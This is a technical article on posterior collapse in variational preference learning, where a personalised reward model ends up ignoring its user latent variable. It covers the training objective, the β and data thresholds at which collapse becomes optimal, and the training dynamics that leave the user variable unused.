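# Posterior collapse in variational preference learning: when a personalised reward model ignores its users

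## How a reward model with a user variable works, and what collapse means

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. They then tune the language model (called the policy in this role) to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually uses one reward model for all users.

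Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a reward model whose scores can differ from user to user. The model uses a few comparisons by one person to infer a vector of numbers, the user variable z, and its scores then depend on both z and the text. Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced the method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). Training can fail through posterior collapse, in which z stops carrying information about the user and everyone gets the same scores. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Kim and Kim reported this failure in preference learning, to their knowledge for the first time. Researchers had known about it for about a decade in variational autoencoders, an older kind of model.

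### Two users, one reward

Pets is a small synthetic data set, one of those that Poddar and colleagues built to test VPL. Every prompt is a request for a text about one kind of pet, and the responses are sentences about birds, dogs, cats or rabbits. Two groups of simulated users both rank birds first and rabbits last, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The groups therefore agree on five of the six possible pairs of animals. Dogs and cats are a contested pair, meaning a pair that different users rank in opposite orders.

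Reward models usually turn scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a user prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Only the difference between the scores matters: 100 against 50 gives the same probability as 50 against 0. Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible.

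The best fit for a contested pair follows from a short calculation that is not in the VPL papers. Let m be the share of comparisons in which users chose the dog sentence, and d the dog sentence's score minus the cat sentence's. The average log-probability of the choices is m log σ(d) + (1 − m) log σ(−d). Its derivative with respect to d is m − σ(d), so the best fit has σ(d) = m. If the two groups are equally large, d is zero and the model scores the sentences equally, although every user prefers one of them. If 70% of the comparisons come from dog lovers, d is about 0.85 and the model ranks dogs first for everyone. The 70% is a correct forecast for a user picked at random, but the ranking is wrong for every cat lover.

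Poddar and colleagues found both outcomes in simulated robot tasks. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to two different places, a single reward averaged the two goals. In a household task, five simulated users ranked places to put a bowl, and the single reward favoured the desk, which most of them had ranked first. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for noise, meaning that a person may not always choose the same way, but it treats an even split between two firm camps the same as an even split among people choosing at random.

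### Adding a user variable

VPL keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces r(x, y), the score of a response y to a prompt x, with r(x, y, z), where z is an unobserved user variable. The only extra requirement is several comparisons known to come from the same person; the method doesn't need a user profile or demographic data. The model infers z from some of these comparisons, called context comparisons, and uses it to predict another, called the target comparison.

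In the version for language models, one step of training runs as follows.

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response, taken together, into an embedding, a vector that represents the text. Poddar and colleagues use the vector at the last token. They compute the embeddings in advance and keep them frozen.
2. For each context comparison, a small network called the pair encoder takes the embeddings of the two responses, with the user's choice between them, and outputs one vector.
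3. A self-attention layer, which weighs the items of a set against one another, combines the vectors from all the context comparisons. The result is a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every dimension of z. Together, the pair encoder and this layer form the encoder.
4. The means and standard deviations define a Gaussian distribution over z, the posterior: the model's estimate of this user, with its uncertainty. Training draws a sample from it, z = μ + s·ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, give this standard form; written so, the sample still lets gradients pass back to μ and s.
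5. The decoder, a second network, takes the embedding of a target response joined to z and outputs a score. It does this for both responses of the target comparison.
6. The loss is the error in predicting the user's choice from the two scores, plus a penalty on the posterior. One gradient update changes encoder and decoder together.

Poddar and colleagues repeat each target comparison four or eight times, each time with a different sample of context comparisons from the same user. They found this essential to learning an effective encoder with larger data sets.

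Because the formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, any amount that z adds equally to both cancels out. A decoder can therefore output scores that change with z and still predict the same choices for every user. To personalise predictions, z has to change the difference between the scores. This is an inference from the mathematics, not a published finding.

Other systems use the same scheme with different components. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), for instance, describes an encoder that can use the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and a linear layer through which z adjusts the model's preference for each option.

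### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each choice averaged over every value that z might take. That average is an integral over an unobserved vector, and Poddar and colleagues note that it is intractable. So they maximise a quantity that lies below its logarithm, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. With the weight β that practitioners add, and with C for a user's context comparisons, y⁺ for the chosen and y⁻ for the rejected response of the target comparison, it reads

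ELBO = average over users of { E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − β · KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)) },

where E is the average over samples of z from the posterior q(z | C).

The first term is the expected log-likelihood. It is high when the decoder, given z, assigns high probability to the user's actual choices. It is the only part of the objective that rewards encoding information about the user in z.

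In the KL term, p(z) is the prior, the distribution over z assumed before any comparison comes in. Kim and Kim use a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. Poddar and colleagues start from the same one, and in their robot tasks they let training adjust its mean and variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the posterior lies from the prior. For a Gaussian posterior and a standard normal prior, each dimension contributes

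½ (μ² + s² − log s² − 1),

which is zero only when μ = 0 and s = 1. A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs about 0.82 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving each user a sharply separate code fitted to a handful of comparisons. It also keeps the codes in the region covered by the prior, from which VPL later draws values of z to train a policy.

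The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalises the posterior for differing from the prior. The derivation gives β = 1, but published runs have used values as low as 0. Below 1, the expression is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, although it is still called one.

The KL term reaches its minimum of zero when the encoder returns the prior regardless of the comparisons it receives. The variable z is then noise, independent of the user's comparisons.

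### Where collapse was first studied

This objective comes from the variational autoencoder, a model that learns compact descriptions of data such as images or sentences. Its encoder maps an input to a distribution over a hidden vector z, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the input from a sample of z. The training objective again balances an expected log-likelihood, here of the input, against a KL term that pulls the posterior towards the prior. After training, z should summarise what is particular to each input. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) reported that in straightforward attempts to do this with text, nearly all runs ended with the posterior equal to the prior, the KL term at zero, and the decoder making no use of the encoder's output. The decoder could still produce plausible sentences because each word in a sentence is a good predictor of the next. *λ-VAE*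 (2026) still treats this collapse as a well-documented failure of these models and lists many proposed remedies.

VPL's decoder receives the prompt and both target responses in full, and predicts only which one the user chose. Unlike an autoencoder's decoder, it does not reconstruct the encoder's input, which in VPL is the context comparisons.

### What counts as collapse

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, define posterior collapse as a local optimum of training at which

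q(z | x) = p(z | x) = p(z) for every input x.

In VPL, the input x is one user's set of comparisons. The encoder outputs an approximate posterior, q(z | x). The exact posterior, p(z | x), follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule, but nobody computes it in practice.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of z. This follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the posterior and prior coincide exactly when the likelihood does not vary with z. For a reward model, the likelihood is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the exact posterior has collapsed when the model assigns the same probabilities to the users' choices whatever z it receives. Collapse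 is a property of one trained model on one data set, and Wang and colleagues point out that the same kind of model can collapse on some data and not on others.

In trained networks the posterior seldom equals the prior exactly, so researchers work with tolerances. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, compare several, including a fixed maximum distance between the two and a version that requires closeness only for most inputs. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) counts a dimension of z as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior stays within 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs. Counting by dimension matters because collapse is often partial. Clapham and colleagues use "posterior collapse" only when every dimension has collapsed, and treat the loss of some dimensions as a separate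 and more common condition. Partial collapse may do no harm in a reward model, because z can have more dimensions than it needs. Poddar and colleagues gave it 512 or 1,024 in their language experiments, far more than it takes to tell two or four types of user apart.

For VPL, the mutual information between the input and z is a better test of collapse than closeness to the prior. He and colleagues use an identity that splits the average KL term into two parts: this mutual information, and the distance between the prior and the posterior averaged over all inputs. Only the mutual information depends on differences between users. When β is close to zero, an encoder can output the same distribution for every user, far from the prior. The KL term is then large even though z contains no information about the user.

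Because an encoder and a decoder can each fail separately, a trained model can be in one of three states.

A *constant encoder* gives every user the same posterior, so the decoder receives only noise. The decoder gains nothing by responding to this noise. Because log σ is concave, it would predict the choices at least as well if it replaced its varying score difference with the average. Kim and Kim observed this state in VPL, where the means drifted to 0, the variances drifted to 1, and replacing z with random noise barely changed the predicted probabilities.

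With an *ignored variable*, the posteriors differ between users, but the decoder predicts the same choices for all of them. By Wang and colleagues' theorem, the exact posterior has collapsed even though the encoder's has not. Some of Kim and Kim's VPL runs look like this: around 90% of the dimensions of z varied between users, while accuracy stayed within about a tenth of a percentage point of a single-reward model's. A decoder could also produce equal accuracy by responding to z in ways that help as often as they hurt, so this result doesn't prove that z was ignored, but users gain nothing in either case. The KL term still penalises differences between posteriors, so one would expect the encoder to become constant when β is sizeable. In those runs β was three millionths, so the penalty was slight.

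With a *used variable*, posteriors differ between users, and the model's predictions on contested pairs change with the posterior. VPL is meant to reach this state.

For our purposes, a reward model has collapsed if its predictions for a user do not depend on that user's context comparisons. This can happen because the encoder gives the same output for every user or because the model ignores the user variable. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, similarly describes the failure as an encoder that is insensitive to the individual combined with a decoder that predicts the population's choices. Kim and Kim use a narrower definition, marking a run as collapsed only when no dimension of the posterior mean varies between users, so they do not count runs where the mean varies but the model ignores it.

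*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses "VPL posterior collapse" for an unrelated problem. There it refers to runs in two simulated robot environments in which the encoder began to output NaN, the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. This numerical failure visibly stops training, whereas a model with a constant encoder or an ignored variable trains smoothly, and its loss falls much as a single-reward model's would.

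### What collapse costs

Poddar and colleagues use the reward model to train a policy. They draw values of z from the prior and train the policy to maximise r(x, y, z) for each, so that it learns a range of behaviours indexed by z. When a new user arrives, the encoder infers z from a few answers, and the policy uses that z to choose its responses. If the ranking of responses is the same for every z, the best behaviour is too. Training then gives the policy no incentive to treat any two users differently, and their answers do nothing to personalise its responses.

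A collapsed model works like a single-reward model. On contested pairs it favours the larger group's preference, as the calculation for dogs and cats showed, or is nearly indifferent if the groups are equal. People in the majority may therefore not notice the collapse. Kim and Kim stress the loss of minority preferences, which are the main reason for having a user variable. An overall accuracy figure can hide this loss. If all six pairings in Pets were equally common and the two groups equally large, a model with no knowledge of its users would be right on the five shared pairings and half the time on the sixth, for an overall accuracy of about 92%.

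VPL also uses z to decide what to ask, since some questions reveal more about a person than others. Everyone in Pets prefers birds to rabbits, for example, so asking about that pair reveals nothing. The method takes sets of two to eight candidate questions, runs every possible combination of answers through the encoder, and picks the set whose answers would carry the most information about z. In the robot experiments, this let the policy do as well with half as many questions. With a constant encoder, every set scores zero, so the choice is arbitrary. The failure is harder to notice when the encoder works but the reward model doesn't use z. The calculation uses only the encoder, so it still ranks the questions, and the answers to the chosen ones do shift z, but they have no effect on what the user receives.

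Poddar and colleagues also propose comparing rewards across users to find responses on which people disagree, and having a model decline to answer when its uncertainty about the user stays high. Collapse makes both uses fail. The comparison shows agreement everywhere, including on dogs and cats. The spread of the posterior, which is meant to measure uncertainty about the user, either no longer responds to what the user has said or no longer affects the scores.

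When users agree, an unused z does no harm. Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on data from a single type of user, and it matched an ordinary reward model to within about a tenth of a percentage point. So a model that ignores z may have failed to learn about its users, or its data may have contained nothing useful about them.

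## Before training: do the data reward a user variable at all?

Even when users disagree, a reward model that ignores them can maximise the ELBO. This depends on how often users disagree, how consistently each of them chooses, how many of a user's choices the model predicts per KL term, and the weight β. A developer can estimate all of these before training. The calculations are not in the VPL papers, but they follow from standard inequalities, and several are consistent with published theorems about related models.

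### One target comparison at β = 1

In the objective that Poddar and colleagues write down, every target comparison comes with a KL term of its own. Take one target and one set of context comparisons C, and write P(choice | z) for the probability that the decoder gives to the user's actual choice. With β = 1, both terms of the ELBO fit into one average over samples of z from the posterior q(z | C):

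ELBO = E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)) = E[log( P(choice | z) · p(z) / q(z | C) )].

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Averaging the fraction over q cancels the q in its denominator, which leaves

ELBO ≤ log ∫ P(choice | z) p(z) dz = log P̄(choice).

P̄ is the decoder's prediction averaged over the prior. The prior is the same for everyone, so P̄ gives all users the same probability for the same pair, however much the context revealed about them. As with dogs and cats, the best such forecast is the share m of users who make each choice. Averaged over users, the ELBO for a pair therefore cannot exceed

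m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m).

A single-reward model with σ(d) = m on every pair reaches this bound with z unused and the KL term at zero, so collapse is optimal. It is also the only optimum unless the context fully determines the user's choice. Equality in Jensen's inequality requires q(z | C) to equal the exact posterior given the target choice, which the encoder does not see. If the user might still choose either response, the same q would have to equal the posterior for both choices, which is possible only if the choice probabilities do not depend on z.

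The context may identify a user as a dog lover beyond doubt, but encoding that information adds the full KL penalty to the loss, and the improvement in a single prediction cannot offset it.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, described the corresponding problem in autoencoders. They call the average KL term the rate R and the average negative log-likelihood the distortion D, and they show that

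H − D ≤ I ≤ R,

where H is the entropy of the data and I the mutual information between the data and z. At β = 1 the ELBO is −(D + R), so it can be no higher than −H. A sufficiently flexible model can reach −H with a rate of zero, or with a high rate and a correspondingly low distortion, and the objective does not favour either. In a toy experiment, they generated data from a hidden variable with two values that carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. A model trained on the ordinary ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly at a rate of 0.0002 nats. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same result. When they trained the same model to hit a rate of 0.5, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the two clusters.

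The tie is possible because an autoencoder encodes the same data it predicts. In VPL, some of the information in z does not help predict the target, so an informative z does worse than an unused one.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when the population consists of several groups. The lower bound on its loss rises with the variance between the groups' choice probabilities. This error is measured relative to a predictor that is given each user's group. The ELBO subtracts a KL penalty for encoding the group, so a user variable can reduce the error without improving the ELBO.

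### Population rates that no single reward can express

The argument assumes that one set of scores can match the population's choice rates, which isn't always possible. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models cannot be represented by a single one.

Majority cycles are the clearest case. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, and everyone chooses without error. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these rates, a single reward would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by log 2 (about 0.69). This is impossible because the score differences round a cycle always sum to zero. The best single reward therefore scores all three equally, and its average log-likelihood is −0.693 per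 comparison, compared with the bound of −0.637.

In principle, z could reduce the gap of about 0.057 nats, but using it may not improve the objective overall. Telling the three types apart adds log 3, or 1.099 nats, to the KL term, while the gain with one target is at most 0.693 nats. So when there is a cycle, collapse is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it may still be. The same is true when the reward network is too small to fit the population's rates.

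### Several targets under one KL term

Matters change if the model has to predict several choices by the same user and pays for z only once. Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be a user's choices on n target pairs. By the same two steps as before, the ELBO cannot exceed minus the joint entropy H(Y₁, …, Yₙ), on average over users. A single-reward model treats the choices as independent, so the best it can reach is minus the sum of their separate entropies. The most that z can add is the difference,

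TC = H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ) − H(Y₁, …, Yₙ),

which is called the total correlation. It is zero exactly when the choices are independent of one another across users. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, derived this relation for variational autoencoders whose decoder predicts each part of the data separately given z. A Bradley–Terry decoder does just that.

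Disagreement between users does not by itself make a user variable useful. If users disagreed about every pair, but a person's choice on one pair did not help predict their choices on others, the total correlation would be zero and no user variable could help.

A small example makes the amounts concrete. Let there be two equally common types of user. A share κ = 0.25 of pairs is contested, so that the two types prefer opposite responses, and on the other pairs both types choose alike. On a contested pair, a user's choice matches the type with probability r = 0.9. (This r is a probability and has nothing to do with the reward r(x, y, z).)

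Without knowing the type, the best prediction for a contested pair is a probability of one half, and the expected loss is log 2 = 0.693 nats. With the type known, the loss falls to the entropy of a 90:10 split, 0.325 nats. Knowing the type thus reduces the loss by 0.368 nats on a contested pair and by nothing on the others, an average of 0.092 nats per target. Encoding the type in z adds a KL term of at least log 2, again 0.693 nats. The total reduction is 0.644 nats for seven targets and 0.736 for eight, so at β = 1 fully encoding the type lowers the total loss once there are at least eight targets.

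That figure is the theoretical minimum. Encoding the user's type takes more nats with VPL's Gaussian posterior and standard normal prior. With one dimension of z, means of +0.9 and −0.9 for the two types and a variance of 0.19, the KL term is 0.83 nats, and a sample still falls on the wrong side of zero about 2% of the time. Using this code improves the training objective only when there are at least ten targets.

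A code that sometimes gets the user's type wrong can improve the ELBO with fewer targets than a complete code needs. If z indicates the wrong type 10% of the time, the KL term is only 0.368 nats, while the expected log-likelihood of seven targets rises by 0.388 nats. With eight targets, a code that is wrong 5% of the time improves the ELBO by 0.082 nats, almost twice the 0.043 nats from full encoding.

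Total correlation sets a looser ceiling, about 0.28 nats for eight targets in the example. An encoder could reach this only by seeing the target choices, as in an autoencoder, because it could then fit z to chance variation in those answers as well as to the user's type. When the encoder sees separate context comparisons instead, only information that carries over from one set of answers to the other helps predict the targets.

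Whether a user with many comparisons counts as many targets depends on whether the training program sums or averages the loss over them. Kim and Kim write the objective with an average over a user's comparisons and one KL term. An average has the weight of a single target, so at β = 1 the bound for one target applies however many comparisons each user has supplied. A sum would weigh all of the user's targets against the one KL term. Averaging over n targets with weight β/n is the same, up to a constant factor, as summing over them with weight β, so averaging over eight targets at β = 0.125 is equivalent to summing over them at β = 1. Poddar and colleagues make copies of each target, but this does not have the same effect as summing, because each copy has its own context and KL term.

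### How small β must be with one target

With a single target, z can pay only if β is below some limit. To find it, start from collapse and let z carry a very small amount of information. Suppose that z raises the probability of one type from ½ to ½ + ε. The KL cost of this shift is about 2ε². On a contested pair, the forecast moves from ½ to ½ + (2r − 1)ε, because a user follows the type only part of the time, and the expected gain is about 2(2r − 1)²ε². Only a share κ of targets is contested. The gain exceeds β times the cost when

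β < κ(2r − 1)².

In the example, this threshold on β is 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. Above it, collapse is optimal even if the context reveals the type with certainty. Full encoding requires a lower β, at most 0.092/0.693 = 0.133. Between the two values, only a partial code does better than collapse.

The value 0.16 is a true limit only if the tiny shift is the most favourable one. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, review the result that when a binary signal passes through a channel that flips it with probability δ, at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of any information about it survives. A contested choice is such a channel, with δ = 1 − r. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013) notes that the fraction is largest as the amount of information sent goes to zero. A Gaussian posterior adds no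 loss in this limit, because for means of ±μ close to zero its KL penalty is μ²/2, which to leading order equals the information it carries about the type.

In practice the context never reveals the user's type with certainty. If the context is a single contested comparison, the user's answer to it is noisy too. The factor (2r − 1)² then applies twice, once for each noisy answer, and the limit drops to 0.25 × 0.64 × 0.64, about 0.10.

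In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) established a threshold of the same kind for classifiers that compress their input. On the wrong side of it, a representation that ignores the input is the global optimum. Their β multiplies the prediction term instead of the compression term, so their thresholds are the inverse of those given here. For two equally common classes with noisy labels, their formula reduces to 1/(2r − 1)². They also trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. The formula gives a threshold of 2.78, and the networks began to learn at 3.25. In VPL's convention, the calculated limit is 0.36 and the observed limit is 0.31. Networks with fewer hidden units needed a still more favourable β. The limits calculated for VPL are therefore probably somewhat optimistic for a real encoder and decoder.

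In two analyses of linear models, the posterior collapses once β is large enough. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, analyse a model that predicts a target from an input through z, with Gaussian noise on the output. When the posterior variance is fixed at the prior's, collapse is complete exactly if β times the noise variance is at least as large as the squared strength of the strongest association between input and target. The prior's variance does not affect this condition. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, study a linear autoencoder with a method from statistical physics that is reliable in practice but not rigorous. Above a certain β, their model collapses however large the data set. More data help only below that threshold, and they conclude that codes carrying a lot of information need relatively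 large data sets.

The same is true of the limit for VPL, which depends on κ and r but not on the number of users, so recruiting more people of the same kind does not change it. Noise in the data raises the threshold in Ichikawa and Hukushima's autoencoder, because the decoder must reproduce the noise too. But it lowers the limit for VPL, because the noise in a user's context answers gives no information about the target.

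### Uncontested, noisy and sparse data

The rows of the table differ in the share of contested pairs and the consistency of the choices. The third column is the average gain per target from knowing the type, and the fourth is the smallest number of targets at which full encoding is better than collapse when β = 1. The last two columns give the β above which collapse is optimal with one target, first for a context that reveals the type and then for a context of one contested comparison.

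| Contested share κ | Match with type r | Gain per target (nats) | Targets needed at β = 1 | β limit, type revealed | β limit, one contested comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.092 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 38 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.033 | 22 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 138 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 689 | 0.002 | 0.00008 |

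The gain and the limit are both proportional to the share of contested pairs. Noise has a stronger effect, because the gain depends on the square of the margin 2r − 1, and on its fourth power when the context is noisy too. Users who follow their type 60% of the time are still predictable in principle, but it may take hundreds of targets before the objective rewards a model for inferring their type.

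Published test data for VPL lie at the favourable end. Poddar and colleagues built the users of UF-P, their larger language data set, from scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user prefers the response with the higher score on one quality. They also removed the responses on which all users agreed or were indecisive, partly to keep uninformative questions out of the context. In the two-user version, this puts both κ and r near 1. Pets keeps its uncontested pairs, so κ is one sixth if all six pairings are equally common. Because its users make no errors, the limit is then also about 0.17. Data from real people will usually have fewer contested pairs than the two-user version of UF-P and more noise than either data set.

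Longer contexts raise the limit towards its ceiling of κ(2r − 1)². With κ = 0.25 and r = 0.9, the limit is 0.10 for a context of one contested comparison, 0.125 for two and 0.15 for four. If the context is instead a random draw from the user's comparisons, most of it is uninformative, and the limit is only about 0.03 for one comparison, 0.08 for four and 0.11 for eight. Eight random comparisons are therefore roughly as informative as two contested ones.

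Errors in the context have a similar effect. Flipping a share f of the context answers multiplies each answer's margin by 1 − 2f. At f = 0.25 the limit for one contested comparison falls from 0.10 to about 0.026, and at f = 0.5 it is zero. Poddar and colleagues flipped answers only when testing a trained model. With 25% of the answers flipped, the model still beat the single-reward models, more clearly with longer contexts. At 50% it only matched an ordinary single-reward model.

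Group sizes also matter. If one type makes up only 10% of users, the average gain per target drops from 0.092 to 0.037 nats. The β limit falls only from 0.16 to about 0.14, because describing users' types also takes fewer nats when most users are alike. Encoding the minority can still improve the objective, but by so little that a developer could easily miss the difference in the training loss.

With more types, each user has to supply more comparisons. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, consider k types of user, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores for a fixed list of items. When the numbers of users and items are similar, roughly k² comparisons per user, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of items, are enough for their algorithm to sort all but a small share of users correctly. Another method might need fewer. The only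 firm minimum they give is one comparison per user, because nothing can be known about a user who makes none. They also point out that types cannot be identified if everyone is indifferent between all items.

These limits describe the best solution to the objective, which training may not find. Kim and Kim's unsuccessful VPL runs used a β far below every limit in the table, so too large a β cannot plausibly explain those failures.

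### What to count in a data set

The two-type example is a simplification, but each quantity in it has a counterpart that a developer can measure or at least bound.

- Count the comparisons per user, and look at the whole distribution. A user needs at least two, one for the context and one as a target, and a high average can conceal many users with only one.
- Estimate the contested share from pairs that several users have judged. If every pair was judged by a single person, κ cannot be observed, and it is worth collecting some overlapping judgements before training.
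- Ask some users the same question twice, to tell firm disagreement from random choice. If errors are independent, a user with r = 0.9 gives the same answer on 82% of repeats. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.
- Check that disagreement carries over from one pair to another. Code each choice as +1 or −1 and correlate users' answers to two contested pairs. In the example the correlation is (2r − 1)², or 0.64 in absolute value. A correlation near zero on most pairs means that there is little for a user variable to summarise, even if κ is high.
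- Count the contested comparisons in a typical context, since the others tell the encoder almost nothing about the type.
- Record the size of the smallest group that the model is supposed to serve, and how many contested comparisons come from it.
- Look for majority cycles among responses that many users have compared. Where they occur, a single-reward model falls short of the population's rates, and the proof that collapse is optimal at β = 1 does not apply.
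- Read the training code to see whether it sums or averages the log-likelihood over a user's targets, and how it scales the KL term. Then compare β with n · κ(2r − 1)², where n is the number of targets summed under one KL term, or 1 if the code averages them. If β is the larger of the two, collapse is the best solution for data like those in the example, and a longer training run will not change that.

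## Why training can leave the user variable unused

Even when β is below its limit, training may not find a solution that uses z. Training starts from random weights, when z carries almost no information about the user, and improves them in small steps. Research on autoencoders has found several reasons why training can end with z unused, and most of them also apply, in altered form, to reward models.

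### A decoder that can do without z

The decoders in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* could do well without z because they saw the preceding words. He et al. credit Chen et al., among others, with observing that the collapsed solution is often a reasonably good local optimum. They add that collapse is more common with strong decoders that build their output piece by piece, so many proposed remedies weaken the decoder.

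In a reward model, "expressive decoder" must mean something different, because the decoder only predicts a choice. The text of the two responses is enough to predict every choice on which users agree, but it doesn't identify the user. In the dogs-and-cats example, a decoder of any size can do no better without z than predict the share m. The decoder's size alone therefore doesn't explain why z goes unused on pairs where users disagree. Two other mechanisms might explain it, though both are inferences, not published findings.

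Memorisation is one cause. If only one user labelled each pair, the training data contain no disagreements about the same pair, so a large decoder can memorise which response won. The gradient that reaches z is proportional to 1 − P(choice), the decoder's remaining error, which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.018 once the chosen response leads by 4 points. A user variable could have predicted the same choices and also generalised to new pairs, but by then using it would barely reduce the training loss. Poddar and colleagues' copying of each target may make this worse, because with eight copies the decoder trains on the same labelled pair eight times in every pass through the data.

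Memorisation probably matters less in Kim and Kim's UF-P runs. Their training sets contain 27,818 samples per user type in both the two-type and four-type versions, which suggests that the same items recur under every type. If the response pairs recur too, the same pair can have conflicting labels, so the decoder can't memorise one answer for it. Training also lasted only two passes over the data. In other data sets, a wide gap between training and held-out accuracy would be a warning sign of memorisation.

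The other mechanism involves how z reaches the score. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of VPL in which a language model processes the target text. Training adjusts this model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. The user variable enters only at the end, when a two-layer network takes it as input alongside the text embedding. Training can therefore adapt a whole language model to the text, while z affects the score only through one small network.

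With z joined to the embedding e in this way, a last network made of a single linear layer would give the score u·e + v·z, and v·z would cancel out of every comparison. The likelihood would then not depend on z, whatever the weights, which Wang, Blei and Cunningham call non-identifiability. A hidden layer removes the exact cancellation, but z still affects the comparison only through hidden units that it affects differently for the two responses. With ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold, these are mainly the units that are on for one response and off for the other. Two answers to the same prompt may have similar embeddings, so there may be few such units at first.

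An older study of robots provides similar evidence. In *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022) trained a policy to adapt to new reward functions. The encoder summarised each function as a vector inferred from a few observations. The rewards varied in three weights, but only one of the vector's three dimensions carried information, and the policy did worse than one that received the true weights. Passing the vector through a layer that spreads each dimension over several outputs helped more than enlarging the network. The layer only partly solved the problem, but the result suggests that the form in which a network receives z can matter more than its capacity.

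### An encoder that lags behind

He and colleagues looked for the cause in the order in which the two networks learn. They rewrite the ELBO for an input x as

log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

The second term is the distance between the encoder's posterior and the exact posterior that the decoder implies. Both start close to the prior. As the decoder begins to link different inputs to different values of z, the exact posterior moves away from the prior, and the encoder's posterior must follow to keep the distance small. If the encoder adapts too slowly, training can instead reduce the distance by undoing the decoder's new links, which moves the exact posterior back towards the prior.

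They observed this in a small autoencoder with a one-dimensional z, trained on synthetic sequences. For 500 data points, they compared the means of the exact posterior with those of the encoder's approximation at four stages of training. Early on, the exact means spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero. Later, the exact means returned to zero too. When they updated the encoder many times before each decoder update, the two sets of means moved into agreement and the model kept using z. This is fairly direct evidence that the encoder's lag caused the collapse in that model.

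In VPL, the encoder's task is harder than the decoder's. The encoder must use a handful of text pairs to identify what distinguishes one user from others, and the prediction loss trains it only through the decoder's response to z. The decoder can start by learning the preferences that all users share directly from the target text.

He and colleagues state their argument for the ordinary ELBO, with β = 1, but in VPL the lag could lead the decoder to ignore z at any β. When the prior is fixed, the KL term contains no decoder weights, so β has no direct effect on the decoder's updates. The decoder learns from the encoder's samples of z, and as long as these are noise, responding to them makes its predictions worse, even at β = 0.

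### Getting away from the collapsed point

In a collapsed model, the user variable z carries no information about the user, and the decoder's output doesn't depend on z. Changing either the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't improve the objective, so the gradient is zero. This point may be a local optimum, where training stays, or a saddle point, which training can leave if both networks change together.

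Studies of linear models suggest that the collapsed solution is often a saddle point. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* proves that in a linear autoencoder the ELBO adds no local optima to those of the exact likelihood. Collapsed solutions can be stable when the developer fixes the decoder's assumed noise too high, but become saddles when the model learns the noise level. Wang and Ziyin find that, in their linear model with a fixed posterior variance, the collapsed point is either the global optimum or a saddle. They leave open how gradient descent behaves near that point, but mention evidence that gradient descent tends towards solutions with few active dimensions.

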